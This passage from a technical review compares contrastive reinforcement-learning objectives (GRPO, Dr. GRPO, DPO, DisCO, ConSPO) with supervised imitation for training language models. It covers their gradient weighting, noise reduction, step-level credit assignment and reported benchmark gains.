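The factor $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are right, and falls to 0.33 when one in eight is right. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, removes the division by $\sigma$ on the grounds that dividing gives very easy and very hard prompts too much weight. The factor is then $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.25 when half the answers are right and 0.11 when one in eight is right. A prompt with one right answer in eight therefore gets 66% as much weight as an evenly split one under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

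Bay and Yearick explain the difference by what each method maximizes. Dr. GRPO maximizes the average pass rate $p$, while GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which changes fastest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. On that scale, an improvement from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they estimated that the division raises the share of the gradient going to extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, where Dr. GRPO stalled. Each simulated prompt was only an adjustable probability of success, so the simulation confirms the algebra but can't show how a language model would generalize from one prompt to another.

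### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

For a group with one right and one wrong answer, the GRPO update is $0.5\,(s_+ - s_-)$. DPO's first step on the same pair is $0.5\beta\,(s_+ - s_-)$. The two updates have the same direction and differ only by the factor $\beta$, which the learning rate can absorb.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, generalize this observation and argue that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. They define a contrastive loss as one whose gradient raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of the others, with weights that depend on the method, and prove that both methods' losses meet this definition. DPO compares a single pair of answers, while GRPO compares the $N$ correct rollouts in a group with the $M$ incorrect ones. On this account, the group matters because it supplies contrasting answers rather than an accurate estimate of the average reward. In their experiments,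 groups of two did nearly as well as groups of 16.

The proof covers right-or-wrong rewards and leaves out the KL penalty. The definition is also broad enough to include SimPO and SLiC-HF, which differ in when they stop widening the gap between better and worse answers and in whether they correct for length. Two methods that fit the definition may therefore produce quite different training runs.

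Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, reach a similar result for agents that plan and use tools over several turns. They prove that DPO and unclipped GRPO are built from the same differences $s_+ - s_-$ and differ only in the positive weights on them. Their conclusion that DPO keeps GRPO's direction of optimization is guaranteed only for a single pair, because different weights can change the direction of a sum over several pairs. Suppose a group has two right answers and one wrong one. Since the start of training, the first right answer has gained 20 log units on the wrong one, and the second has gained nothing. GRPO weights the two pairs equally, while DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.5, so it concentrates on the second pair.

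Their own experiments suggest that such differences matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on whole trajectories and compared this with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for this kind of agent.

| Benchmark | DPO on whole trajectories | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (search) | 61.6% | 69.6% |
| 2Wiki (search) | 61.5% | 77.2% |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 21.3% | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30.0% | 40.0% |

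Old data probably doesn't explain the gap, because Truong and colleagues built their pairs from the current policy's rollouts. But they kept only the best and worst of every four rollouts, so DPO also trained on fewer comparisons. When they added comparisons between matching steps of the two trajectories, the scores rose to 76.0%, 76.0%, 36.2% and 43.3%, higher than Flow-GRPO's on every benchmark except 2Wiki.

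Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, applies the stricter test of whether algebra can turn one loss into the other. Gaikwad tries to reduce the loss of each of 33 methods to a standard form, and ten of them, including DPO, reduce to the same one. GRPO can't be reduced at all, because the weight it puts on a pair depends on which other answers are in the group.

The proof is an example in which answers $a$ and $b$ have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. In a group of two, their advantages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2.0. If two answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 join the group, the mean falls to 0.425 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.44. The gap between $a$ and $b$ shrinks to about 0.9 (0.89 with the paper's rounding). Because $b$'s advantage changes from −1 to about +0.4, GRPO raises the probability of $b$ in the larger group instead of lowering it.

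DPO can also produce the change of sign. If a developer ran it on all six pairs from the four answers, $b$ would win two of its three comparisons, and the first update would raise it on balance. The two methods differ in how they weight the pair $a$ and $b$. For a given policy, DPO gives that pair the same weight whatever else is in the dataset, while GRPO's weight depends on the other answers in the group. With right-or-wrong rewards, the sign can't change, because a correct answer in a mixed group is always above average, but the weight still varies. A pair gets 0.5 in a group of two, and each of the three pairs in the addition example gets 0.14.

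The two positions are therefore compatible, and Gaikwad cites Wu and colleagues as consistent with the proof. Wu and colleagues show which direction each pair pushes the model, while Gaikwad proves that no rewriting makes the weights match. The weights also determine when training stops. DPO's weights shrink as a pair moves away from the reference model, while GRPO's fall to zero once all the rollouts for a prompt receive the same reward. "GRPO is DPO" is therefore accurate for one step on one pair but misleading for a whole training run.

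### Methods built around the contrast

Some researchers have written the comparison into the reinforcement-learning objective from the start. An early example is Contrastive Policy Gradient (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024), which was designed for judges that give each whole answer a numerical score. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, describe a simple loss for rewards of this kind. It takes two answers sampled from the policy and penalizes the squared difference between their reward gap and $\beta$ times their log-likelihood gap:

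$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)} - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and rewards of 1 for 85 and 0 for 75, the loss is zero when the log-likelihood gap is 2, which makes 85 about 7.4 times as likely as 75. The update widens a smaller gap and narrows a larger one. IPO does the same but uses one target gap for every pair. Another version of the loss measures the gap relative to a reference model.

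In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) start from GRPO's contrastive form but object to the factor that multiplies it, which gives a prompt with one correct answer in ten less weight than an evenly split one. They argue that training should take advantage of the rare correct answer. When they removed the factor while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that the model always answered correctly rose faster, and the share it never answered correctly fell further. By their own formulas, Dr. GRPO increases the bias against hard prompts, although they say it lessens it. At a pass rate of 10%, a prompt gets 60% of the maximum weight under GRPO and 36% under Dr. GRPO.

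In its basic form, DisCO maximizes the average difference in score between right and wrong answers, weighting every mixed prompt equally. An answer's score is either its average log-likelihood per token or the average ratio of its tokens' current probabilities to their probabilities at sampling, without clipping. A limit on the KL divergence from the previous policy keeps each update small. The full method also adjusts for groups in which wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 7% over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. When a group has only one correct answer, that answer may be a lucky guess, and equal weighting gives it more influence than GRPO would. They don't measure the effect of this.

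*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, Alibaba and two other institutions, proposes a different change, called **ConSPO**. The researchers object to GRPO for two reasons. First, its clipped ratios measure how much an answer's probability has changed since sampling, not how likely the answer is now. If the probability of the right answer, 85, rises from 0.30 to 0.32 while that of the wrong answer, 75, falls from 0.36 to 0.35, GRPO's objective improves even though 75 is still more likely. Second, every wrong answer in a group gets the same advantage, however often the model writes it.

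ConSPO addresses both with a loss based on InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018 for learning representations of data. InfoNCE trains a model to pick the one correct item from a line-up of distractors. Here the items are answers, and each is measured by its average log-likelihood per token, $\ell$. For $N_+$ correct answers, indexed by $i$, and the incorrect answers in the same group, indexed by $j$, training maximizes

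$$\frac{\tau}{N_+} \sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{(\ell_i^+ - m)/\tau}}{e^{(\ell_i^+ - m)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\ell_j^-/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking correct answer $i$ from the line-up. The temperature $\tau$, which is separate from the sampling temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours likely answers. The margin $m$ lowers the correct answer's score, so training keeps widening its lead over the wrong ones for longer. With one right and one wrong answer, the formula reduces to SimPO's loss, apart from its overall scale.

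The push on a correct answer is proportional to one minus its probability of being picked, so it weakens as that answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong ones. The loss divides the opposing push among the wrong answers in proportion to $e^{\ell_j^-/\tau}$, so more likely wrong answers are penalized more. In the addition example, the average log-probability per token is −0.51 for 75 and −1.15 for 84. With $\tau = 1$, ConSPO would push 75 down 1.9 times as hard as 84, whereas GRPO gives both the same advantage.

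On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, ConSPO averaged 44.4 over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.0 for GRPO and 33.5 before training. The best of the other methods tested reached 42.8. ConSPO also beat GRPO by 1.8 to 3.7 points on four other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In these tests, DisCO beat GRPO by 1.7 points on the 1.5B model and 0.3 on the 7B model, much less than in the DisCO paper, although the two papers used different sets of benchmarks.

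The heavier penalty on likely wrong answers probably isn't the main reason for ConSPO's gain, because the experiments used $\tau = 10$, which cuts the difference between 75 and 84 from 90% to about 7%. Performance fell when $\tau$ was too small, which the researchers attribute to updates that concentrate on a few wrong answers. At $\tau = 10$, ConSPO differs from GRPO more in how much each prompt counts. The table gives the total upward push on the correct answers in a group of eight, which equals the total downward push on the incorrect ones. The ConSPO figures follow from its formula when $\tau$ is large compared with the differences in $\ell$. Figures can be compared only within a row, because each method has its own scale and learning rate.

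| Method | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| DisCO, basic form | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ConSPO, $\tau = 10$ | about 0.88 | about 0.80 | about 0.50 |

ConSPO gives hard prompts the most weight and nearly solved ones the least. Replacing its InfoNCE-style loss with a plain difference between right and wrong answers lowered the average from 44.4 to 42.7. That swap changes the weighting of both prompts and wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each.

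Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. The margin $m$ rises to only 0.01, which at $\tau = 10$ changes the weights by less than 0.1%. Yet the average was 44.1 without the margin and 43.9 with a margin fixed throughout training. Differences of half a point therefore mean little here. The 4.4-point lead over GRPO is much larger than that, but DisCO's 0.3-point lead on the 7B model is smaller.

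**Showing the model the other answers.** All of these methods compute an answer's likelihood without showing the model the rival answers. During training, Li, Lan and Qi add the wrong answers to the prompt when the model evaluates a right one, and the right answers when it evaluates a wrong one. At test time the model gets only the question, so the benefit has to carry over to a prompt without the extra answers. Their method raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on four mathematics benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.9 points, with larger gains for the weaker model.

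## Why does subtracting the worse answer improve the gradient?

When the answers are fresh samples from the current model, subtracting the wrong ones leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. For a given prompt, raising only the right answers points the same way. The proof uses the fact that also justifies baselines: an answer's score, the direction that raises its log-likelihood, averages to zero over the model's own answers. Let $p$ be the pass rate, $\mu_+$ the average score of the right answers and $\mu_-$ the average score of the wrong ones. Then

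$$p\,\mu_+ + (1-p)\,\mu_- = 0$$

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = \mu_+ + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mu_+ = \frac{\mu_+}{1-p}$$

On average, then, subtracting the wrong answers only makes the update longer, as a higher learning rate would. Probabilities sum to 1, so raising the total probability of the right answers already lowers that of the wrong ones. If the model answers "What is 47 + 38?" correctly 30% of the time, the contrastive update is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as long as the imitative one.

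The result also holds for small groups. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an update that averages the scores of the right answers among $N$ samples. The expected update is $1-(1-p)^N$ times the gradient of $\log p$. *SERA* (2026) shows that if the update also subtracts the group's average score, the factor is $1-(1-p)^{N-1}$. With four samples and a pass rate of 30%, the factors are 0.76 and 0.66. The expected contrastive update is slightly smaller here because it skips groups with no right answer, but it has the same direction.

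Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, plain REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO all follow the gradient of each prompt's pass rate, $p$, and differ only in how much weight they give each prompt. Rejection sampling roughly maximizes the average of $\log p$, so it gives a prompt with a 10% pass rate a weight of 10, compared with 3.3 under GRPO and 1 under REINFORCE. At a 90% pass rate, the weights are 1.1, 3.3 and 1. Rejection sampling therefore favours hard prompts more than GRPO does, even though it trains only on right answers, so a developer can reweight prompts without using the wrong ones. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these weightings to the plain pass rate.

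The wrong answers can still help by reducing noise. They can also change the direction of the update when the expected score is not zero. This happens when a developer takes several steps on one batch, trains on stored answers from another source, or divides each answer's score by its length, as the original GRPO does.

### Less noise from the same answers

Training estimates these averages from a few answers per prompt, and one estimate can be much noisier than another with the same average. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) links large errors in the gradient to unstable updates and, in severe cases, policy collapse.

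Two answers to one prompt often share a style, an opening and much of their content. Imitating the right answer raises all of that along with whatever made it right, and subtracting a wrong answer cancels the shared part. Wu and colleagues turn this intuition into a result about control variates. A control variate is a random quantity that fluctuates together with the one being estimated, so subtracting a multiple of it removes some of the fluctuation. If $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the scores of a right and a wrong answer, then

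$$\text{Var}(g_+ - c\,g_-) = \text{Var}(g_+) + c^2\,\text{Var}(g_-) - 2c\,\text{Cov}(g_+, g_-)$$

The coefficient $c = \text{Cov}(g_+, g_-)/\text{Var}(g_-)$ minimizes the variance, multiplying it by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. With $\rho = 0.8$, 36% of the variance remains.

Subtraction reduces the variance only if the covariance is positive and $c$ is between zero and twice its best value. In GRPO, using the group average as the baseline fixes $c$ at 1. If the two scores have equal variance, $c = 1$ reduces the variance only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. At $\rho = 0.8$ it leaves 40% of the original variance, which is close to the best possible, but at $\rho = 0$ it doubles the variance.

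Ordinary on-policy training does not seem to meet the first condition. For a fixed prompt, the model draws each answer independently, so knowing which right answer came up doesn't help predict which wrong answer will, and the covariance is zero. Pooling many prompts doesn't obviously help, because $\mu_-$ points away from $\mu_+$ on every prompt. If all the prompts have the same pass rate, the pooled covariance is zero or negative. Wu and colleagues argue, by contrast, that two answers from the same model to the same prompt will typically be correlated. They also say that GRPO may be ineffective with independently generated samples, although they have training from scratch in mind.

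Subtraction can still reduce noise relative to the signal because it also lengthens the average update, so variance alone is a misleading measure. If the scores of a right and a wrong answer are independent and equally noisy, subtracting one from the other doubles the variance. At a pass rate of 50%, it also doubles the length of the average update, which quadruples the squared signal, so the variance relative to the squared signal halves. At a pass rate of 10%, the squared signal grows by only 23%, so the pair is noisier than the right answer alone.

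Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives a less noisy gradient from the same samples. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that, for a right-or-wrong reward $r$, the constant baseline that minimizes the average squared weight is the pass rate $p$. Consider a habit unrelated to correctness, such as opening with "Sure". Without a baseline, each answer's push on that habit has weight $r$, and $r^2$ averages $p$. With the baseline, the weight is $r-p$, and its square averages $p(1-p)$. The variance of this irrelevant push is therefore multiplied by $1-p$.

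Subtracting the worse answer reduces the noise in the gradient by 10% when the pass rate is 10%, by 50% when it is 50%, and by 90% when it is 90%. When nine answers in ten are right, imitation mostly reinforces whatever the model happened to write, and the one failure provides much of the information. Very hard prompts produce little of this noise, so there is little to remove.

GRPO has to estimate the pass rate from the group, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) objects that a baseline from so few samples is itself noisy. It puts the increase in the variance of the advantage at a factor of $1 + 1/G$ for a group of $G$ answers, or about 12% for 8 answers and 6% for 16. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain why the cost fades. Before the division by the standard deviation, and apart from a constant factor, the group's update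 is an average over pairs:

$$\frac{1}{G(G-1)} \sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

Here $r_i$ and $s_i$ are answer $i$'s reward and score. Only pairs with different rewards contribute. This average is a U-statistic. It equals the oracle update, which uses the true pass rate, plus an error that shrinks faster than the oracle update's own noise as the group grows. With large groups, it therefore does almost as well as the oracle update.

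These calculations agree with the measurements in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, where subtracting the average score generally lowered the variance of the gradient, especially with few rollouts. The paper gives no theoretical guarantee of this for its estimator.

The condition in Wu and colleagues' proposition better fits pairs that a developer builds to be alike. If two solutions branch from the same half-finished one, the shared opening contributes identical terms to both scores, and subtraction removes them exactly. The drawback is that the update doesn't teach the model whether the opening was good.

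### Features that both answers share

Choosing similar pairs also changes the direction of the update. A toy model with three possible answers, A, B and C, shows how. Only A is right. Each answer has two features, and the model has one adjustable weight per feature:

$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\theta_1 \phi_1(y) + \theta_2 \phi_2(y)}$$

The weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ start at zero, so the model starts at $\pi_0$. A has features (1, 1), B has (1, 0) and C has (0, 0). The first feature might be an opening that A and B share, and the second might be the correct final step.

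In this model, an answer's score is its features minus the average features, which start at (0.3, 0.1). With a learning rate of 1, one SFT step on A therefore moves the weights by (1, 1) − (0.3, 0.1) = (0.7, 0.9). A contrastive step on A over B moves them by (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), because the average features cancel, as does the feature that A and B share.

| Answer | Start | After SFT on A | After A over B |
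|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| B, wrong but similar | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| C, wrong and different | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| A's probability divided by B's | 0.50 | 1.23 | 1.36 |

SFT raised both A and B. The contrastive step raised A by less than SFT did, but it raised A more relative to B. If the only goal were a higher pass rate on this prompt, the SFT step would be better.

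Contrasting A with B teaches the model the difference between them. The advantage appears on other prompts that use the same weights, but only if that difference matters there. Suppose a second prompt has two equally likely answers, a right one with features (0, 1) and a wrong one with (1, 0). The SFT step raises the right answer's probability to 0.55, and the contrastive step raises it to 0.73. But if the right answer has features (1, 0) and the wrong one has (0, 0), the SFT step raises that probability to 0.67 and the contrastive step leaves it at 0.50.

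The example is consistent with the proof about averages. If the model supplied the wrong answers, it would write C 3.5 times as often as B. The pair A over C moves the weights by (1, 1). Averaging the two contrasts in those proportions gives (0.78, 1), which is the SFT step of (0.7, 0.9) divided by 0.9. The direction changed because the example always used the near miss, B, as the wrong answer.

In a language model, the shared features include tokens. When 85 is the chosen answer and 84 the rejected one, the leading "8" contributes the same term to both log-likelihoods and cancels, so the update acts only on the last digit. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, analyse cases where the text before a token differs slightly between the two answers. They assume that the model's next-token predictions are still similar. Under that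 assumption, DPO has almost no effect on a token that both answers share if the two answers are about equally likely. Where the answers differ, DPO raises the chosen token, lowers the rejected one, and barely moves the rest of the vocabulary.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the same spillover in real models. SFT on the chosen answers alone also made the rejected answers more likely, on both of the preference datasets used. DPO always produced a wider margin between the two. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and pairs from models of different ability, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a different dataset, both became less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this difference partly to how distinct the paired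 answers were.

### Moving probability from bad answers to good ones

Tajwar and colleagues also explain more generally what the negative gradient does. They classify objectives by how they measure the policy's distance from the best policy, which they call the target. The forward KL divergence averages over the target's answers and penalizes the policy for missing any of them, so it is "mode-covering". The reverse KL divergence averages over the policy's own answers and penalizes it for giving answers that are unlikely under the target. This makes it "mode-seeking", because the policy can do well by concentrating on some of the good answers.

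Their lemmas show which group each training method belongs to. SFT on stored answers, weighted by their quality, minimizes a forward KL divergence. On-policy reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes a reverse KL divergence, as the algebra behind DPO shows. On-policy weighted imitation is in the same group as reinforcement learning, even though it has no negative gradient. This fits the proof above, since the wrong answers shouldn't change the gradient's average direction when the samples come from the current model.

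The difference between the two divergences shows up within a single step. Suppose the target gives two good answers, X and Y, a probability of 0.45 each and a bad answer, Z, 0.10. The policy currently gives them 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. Assume also that each answer has its own logit, the adjustable number that sets its probability before rescaling. With a learning rate of 1, one step on each divergence gives:

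| Answer | Target | Current | After forward KL step | After reverse KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The forward step narrows X's lead over Y from a factor of 4 to 3.4, while the reverse step widens it to 5.1. Tajwar and colleagues prove several inequalities of this kind. They expect the difference to matter when developers stop training early, because both methods eventually reach the target in this simple setting. The theorem covers single steps with independent logits, but the logits of a language model are not independent.

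DPO and IPO on stored pairs do not minimize the reverse KL divergence, so Tajwar and colleagues prove a separate lemma for them. Let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, $\eta$ the learning rate and $c_2$ the weight on the negative gradient. For a small step, the negative gradient adds

$$\eta\, c_2\,\big(\lVert s_- \rVert^2 - s_+ \cdot s_-\big)$$

to the growth of the margin. This is positive unless the two scores are strongly aligned. Averaged over the model's own answers, $s_+ \cdot s_-$ is zero, so for any chosen answer there is always some rejected answer that makes the margin grow faster. That is the condition in the lemma: an "appropriate" dataset exists. It does not promise that a particular dataset is appropriate.

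For subtraction to also make the chosen answer more likely than it would be under imitation, $s_+ \cdot s_-$ must be zero or negative on average over the data. In the toy example, $s_+ \cdot s_-$ is 0.40 for A and B, so subtracting B raises A less than imitation alone would. It still widens the margin, because $\lVert s_- \rVert^2$ is larger, at 0.50. For A and C the product is −0.30, so subtracting C would raise A more than imitation alone. Near misses are therefore good for isolating the feature that matters but bad for raising the chosen answer, while the opposite is true of unrelated failures.

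The probability taken from a rejected answer must also go to other answers. With independent logits, a push against one answer raises each other answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so most of the gain goes to the most likely one. If A, B and C start at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, a single push against B, with no matching push for A, moves them to 0.07, 0.06 and 0.88. This is fast progress if C is good, but it moves probability to the wrong place if C is bad or nobody has judged it.

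### Which steps deserve the credit

Long solutions can also contain useless steps and still reach the correct final answer. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. One of the model's solutions correctly adds the gifts to get $45, computes 100 × 2 = 200 as the total Betty needs, then goes back to halving 100 and correctly concludes that she still needs $5. A checker that tests only the final answer accepts this solution, and training the model to imitate it makes the pointless doubling more likely too.

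Failed attempts can show that such a step is harmful. Suppose the model tries the problem 100 times. The doubling appears in 40 attempts, of which 10 succeed, and is absent from 60, of which 45 succeed, so the overall pass rate is 55%. Imitating only the successes reinforces the step in the 10 successes that contain it and leaves the 30 failures unused. Subtracting a baseline of 0.55 gives the step a weight of +0.45 in each of those successes and −0.55 in each of those failures. The average weight is −0.30, which is the 25% success rate with the step minus the 55% overall rate.

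With one update on all 100 attempts, both methods still make the doubling rarer. Imitation does so because the 45 successes without the doubling outweigh the 10 with it. The methods differ when the data are reused. However long imitation trains on the 55 successes, its best fit includes the doubling 18% of the time (10 of 55). A contrastive loss can push that rate lower without new samples. Small datasets make imitation worse, because a developer who keeps one success per problem may keep a flawed one with nothing to offset it.

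Setlur and colleagues tested this danger by inserting steps that usually lead to a wrong answer into solutions that still reached the right one. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the SFT model that had supplied the steps.

Comparing whole answers is crude because it pushes the sound and useless steps of a solution in the same direction. These errors average out over many fresh samples, but a stored dataset may contain only a few pairs per problem. In one set of experiments, DPO on ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions did not improve on SFT.

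Setlur and colleagues therefore assign credit to each step. The value of a partial solution is the probability that the model reaches the right answer when it continues from there. A step's advantage is the change in that value when the step is added. They estimate the values by sampling continuations, and count a partial solution as successful if at least one of five continuations would reach the right answer. In each wrong solution, they find the first step at which the value is lowest, called the "first pit". They cut the solution off there and use it as the rejected answer, with a correct solution as the chosen one. A fuller version also searches correct solutions for steps with low values and rejects those. Training on step-level pairs worked about as well as having eight times as much data.

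Their theorem explains what such pairs teach. It considers pairs that share a partial solution and differ in the next step, with the chosen step drawn according to its advantage over the rejected one. DPO on these pairs has the same best policy as a form of reinforcement learning that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i e^{A_i/\beta}\, \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

where $y_i$ is now a whole step and $A_i$ is its advantage. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step with an advantage of 0.3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −0.3. All the weights are positive, so this equivalent objective contains no negative gradient. The failures help because they reveal which steps are harmful, and a weighted form of imitation could use the same information. The practical method only approximates the theorem, since a complete correct solution and a truncated wrong one need not share a beginning.

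The argument also depends on accurate advantages. If most of the sampled continuations include a useless step and still succeed, the step looks valuable. Training then makes it more common, and its estimated value rises further. Using the best of five continuations reduces noise in the estimates but can't correct a judge that accepts flawed reasoning.

The benefit also depends on the starting model. Setlur and colleagues trained a small model to find paths through star-shaped graphs, where the only hard choice is the first node after the centre. During SFT, the model tended to memorize that node for the training graphs. Step-level DPO greatly reduced errors on new graphs when it started from the SFT checkpoints at iterations 60 and 200, but when it started from iteration 580 it did no better than more SFT. By then the model had memorized the hard node so well that its sampled paths on the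 training graphs rarely contained mistakes to learn from.

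## How much does it gain over supervised training in experiments?

Reported gains over supervised training range from almost nothing to the equivalent of eight times as much data, largely because the experiments compare different things. Contrastive training is clearly better when the starting model rarely produces good answers. When the model keeps generating new answers and a checker filters them, training on only the correct ones can come within a point of GRPO.

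Contrastive training and imitation are hard to compare fairly because imitation trains only on the right answers. If a developer samples eight answers per prompt at a pass rate of 30%, contrastive training uses all eight, while imitation uses 2.4 on average and would need about 27 samples to train on eight right ones. The developer can match the number of answers sampled or the number trained on, but not both. Most of the studies below match the number sampled, so the imitation run usually does less computation per batch.

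### Stored preference pairs

Tajwar and colleagues built a series of tests that vary how likely the starting model is to produce the best answers. In the simplest test, an answer is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward is the average of its tokens' scores. The highest-scoring tokens are ones the starting model rarely writes in one version of this test, and roughly the ones it writes most in the other.

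Four methods learned from the same stored answers. Best-of-N imitates the highest-scoring of several answers, and reward-weighted regression imitates all of them but gives better ones more weight. The third method adds a term to best-of-N that lowers the likelihood of the worse answers, and the fourth is IPO. Comparing best-of-N with and without the added term is the cleanest test here because nothing else changes. The term clearly improved the results in both versions and closed most of the gap to IPO. In the version where good answers were already likely, IPO had a smaller lead over the better imitative method, and best-of-N beat IPO when answers were one token long.

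The next three tasks used language models and rewards based on length. Min Length rewards short answers, and Mode Length rewards answers close to the dataset's average length. Skew Length also rewards short answers, but 95% of the stored answers are cut to mostly short lengths and the other 5% are ordinary samples from the SFT model. DPO did much better than supervised training on the chosen answers in Min Length and Skew Length, and about equally well in Mode Length.

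Part of DPO's lead on the length tasks comes from their design. The reward keeps rising as answers get shorter, but even perfect SFT only reproduces the chosen answers. If lengths were spread evenly between 0 and 400 tokens, the shorter of two answers would average 133 tokens, and SFT would stop there. DPO can keep shortening its answers toward zero.

Tajwar and colleagues then ran experiments on ordinary chat data. On AlpacaFarm, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two answers per prompt, and a reward model picked the better one. On UltraFeedback, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on answers from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In both cases, DPO raised the average reward much more than SFT on the chosen answers did. The paper plots these results, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

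Both methods used the same pairs, but DPO took at least roughly twice the computation per pair because it also processed the rejected answers and needed likelihoods from the reference model. The AlpacaFarm reward model both labelled the pairs and scored the trained models. Tajwar and colleagues note that preference labels usually favour much longer answers. Real preference data would then be among the cases where contrast helps, but some of the gain in reward may come only from longer answers.

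DPO also beat imitation in Min Length and Skew Length when every method sampled from the current model, and again made little difference in Mode Length. The Allen Institute's experience with Olmo 3 is consistent with a benefit from contrast, since reasoning traces that hurt the model under SFT helped it as chosen answers in DPO pairs.

### Wrong solutions to mathematics problems

Setlur and colleagues measured how much less training data a model needs when it also learns from wrong solutions. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions modelled on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They then ran SFT on DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B with training sets of increasing size. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, they had an SFT model attempt each training problem 100 times and kept up to four different correct solutions to each. They compared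 both methods with DPO on pairs that isolate a bad step.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning did as well as SFT trained on twice as many problems, and step-level DPO did as well as SFT trained on eight times as many. The error rate under SFT fell slowly with the number of training problems $D$, roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. If those trends hold, eight times the data lowers the error rate by only 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

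Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the fairer baseline because it also trains on the model's own solutions. The saving over this baseline is fourfold, which corresponds to about 19% fewer errors on GSM8K and 7% fewer on MATH.

The number of problems and of calls to the stronger models was the same throughout, but the amount of sampling differed. For each problem, step-level DPO estimates the chance of success after every step of eight wrong solutions. With ten steps per solution and five continuations per step, that takes 400 continuations. But more sampling probably wouldn't have let imitation catch up. When Setlur and colleagues kept the problems fixed and increased the number of self-generated correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, performance levelled off, and on GSM8K it got worse. They attribute this to flawed steps that a check of the final answer misses.

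With ordinary pairs, DPO had no advantage over SFT, and tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent DPO from making the model worse. The eightfold figure therefore depends on finding the bad steps as well as on the contrastive loss.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang and colleagues, 2024) keeps pairs of whole solutions instead. It adds a supervised term on the correct solution and repeats sampling and training for several rounds. Pang and colleagues also observed the spillover from SFT described earlier.

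### Training on right answers alone or wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They trained one model only by rewarding right answers and another only by penalizing wrong ones, and compared both with PPO and GRPO, which use both kinds of feedback.

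Qwen3-4B can reason at length before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode switched off. It scored 94.0% on the MATH test set after negative-only training and 93.9% after GRPO, close to the 94.5% the original model scores with the mode on. Positive-only training did not improve the model and significantly lowered pass@k on MATH and on AMC23, another competition set.

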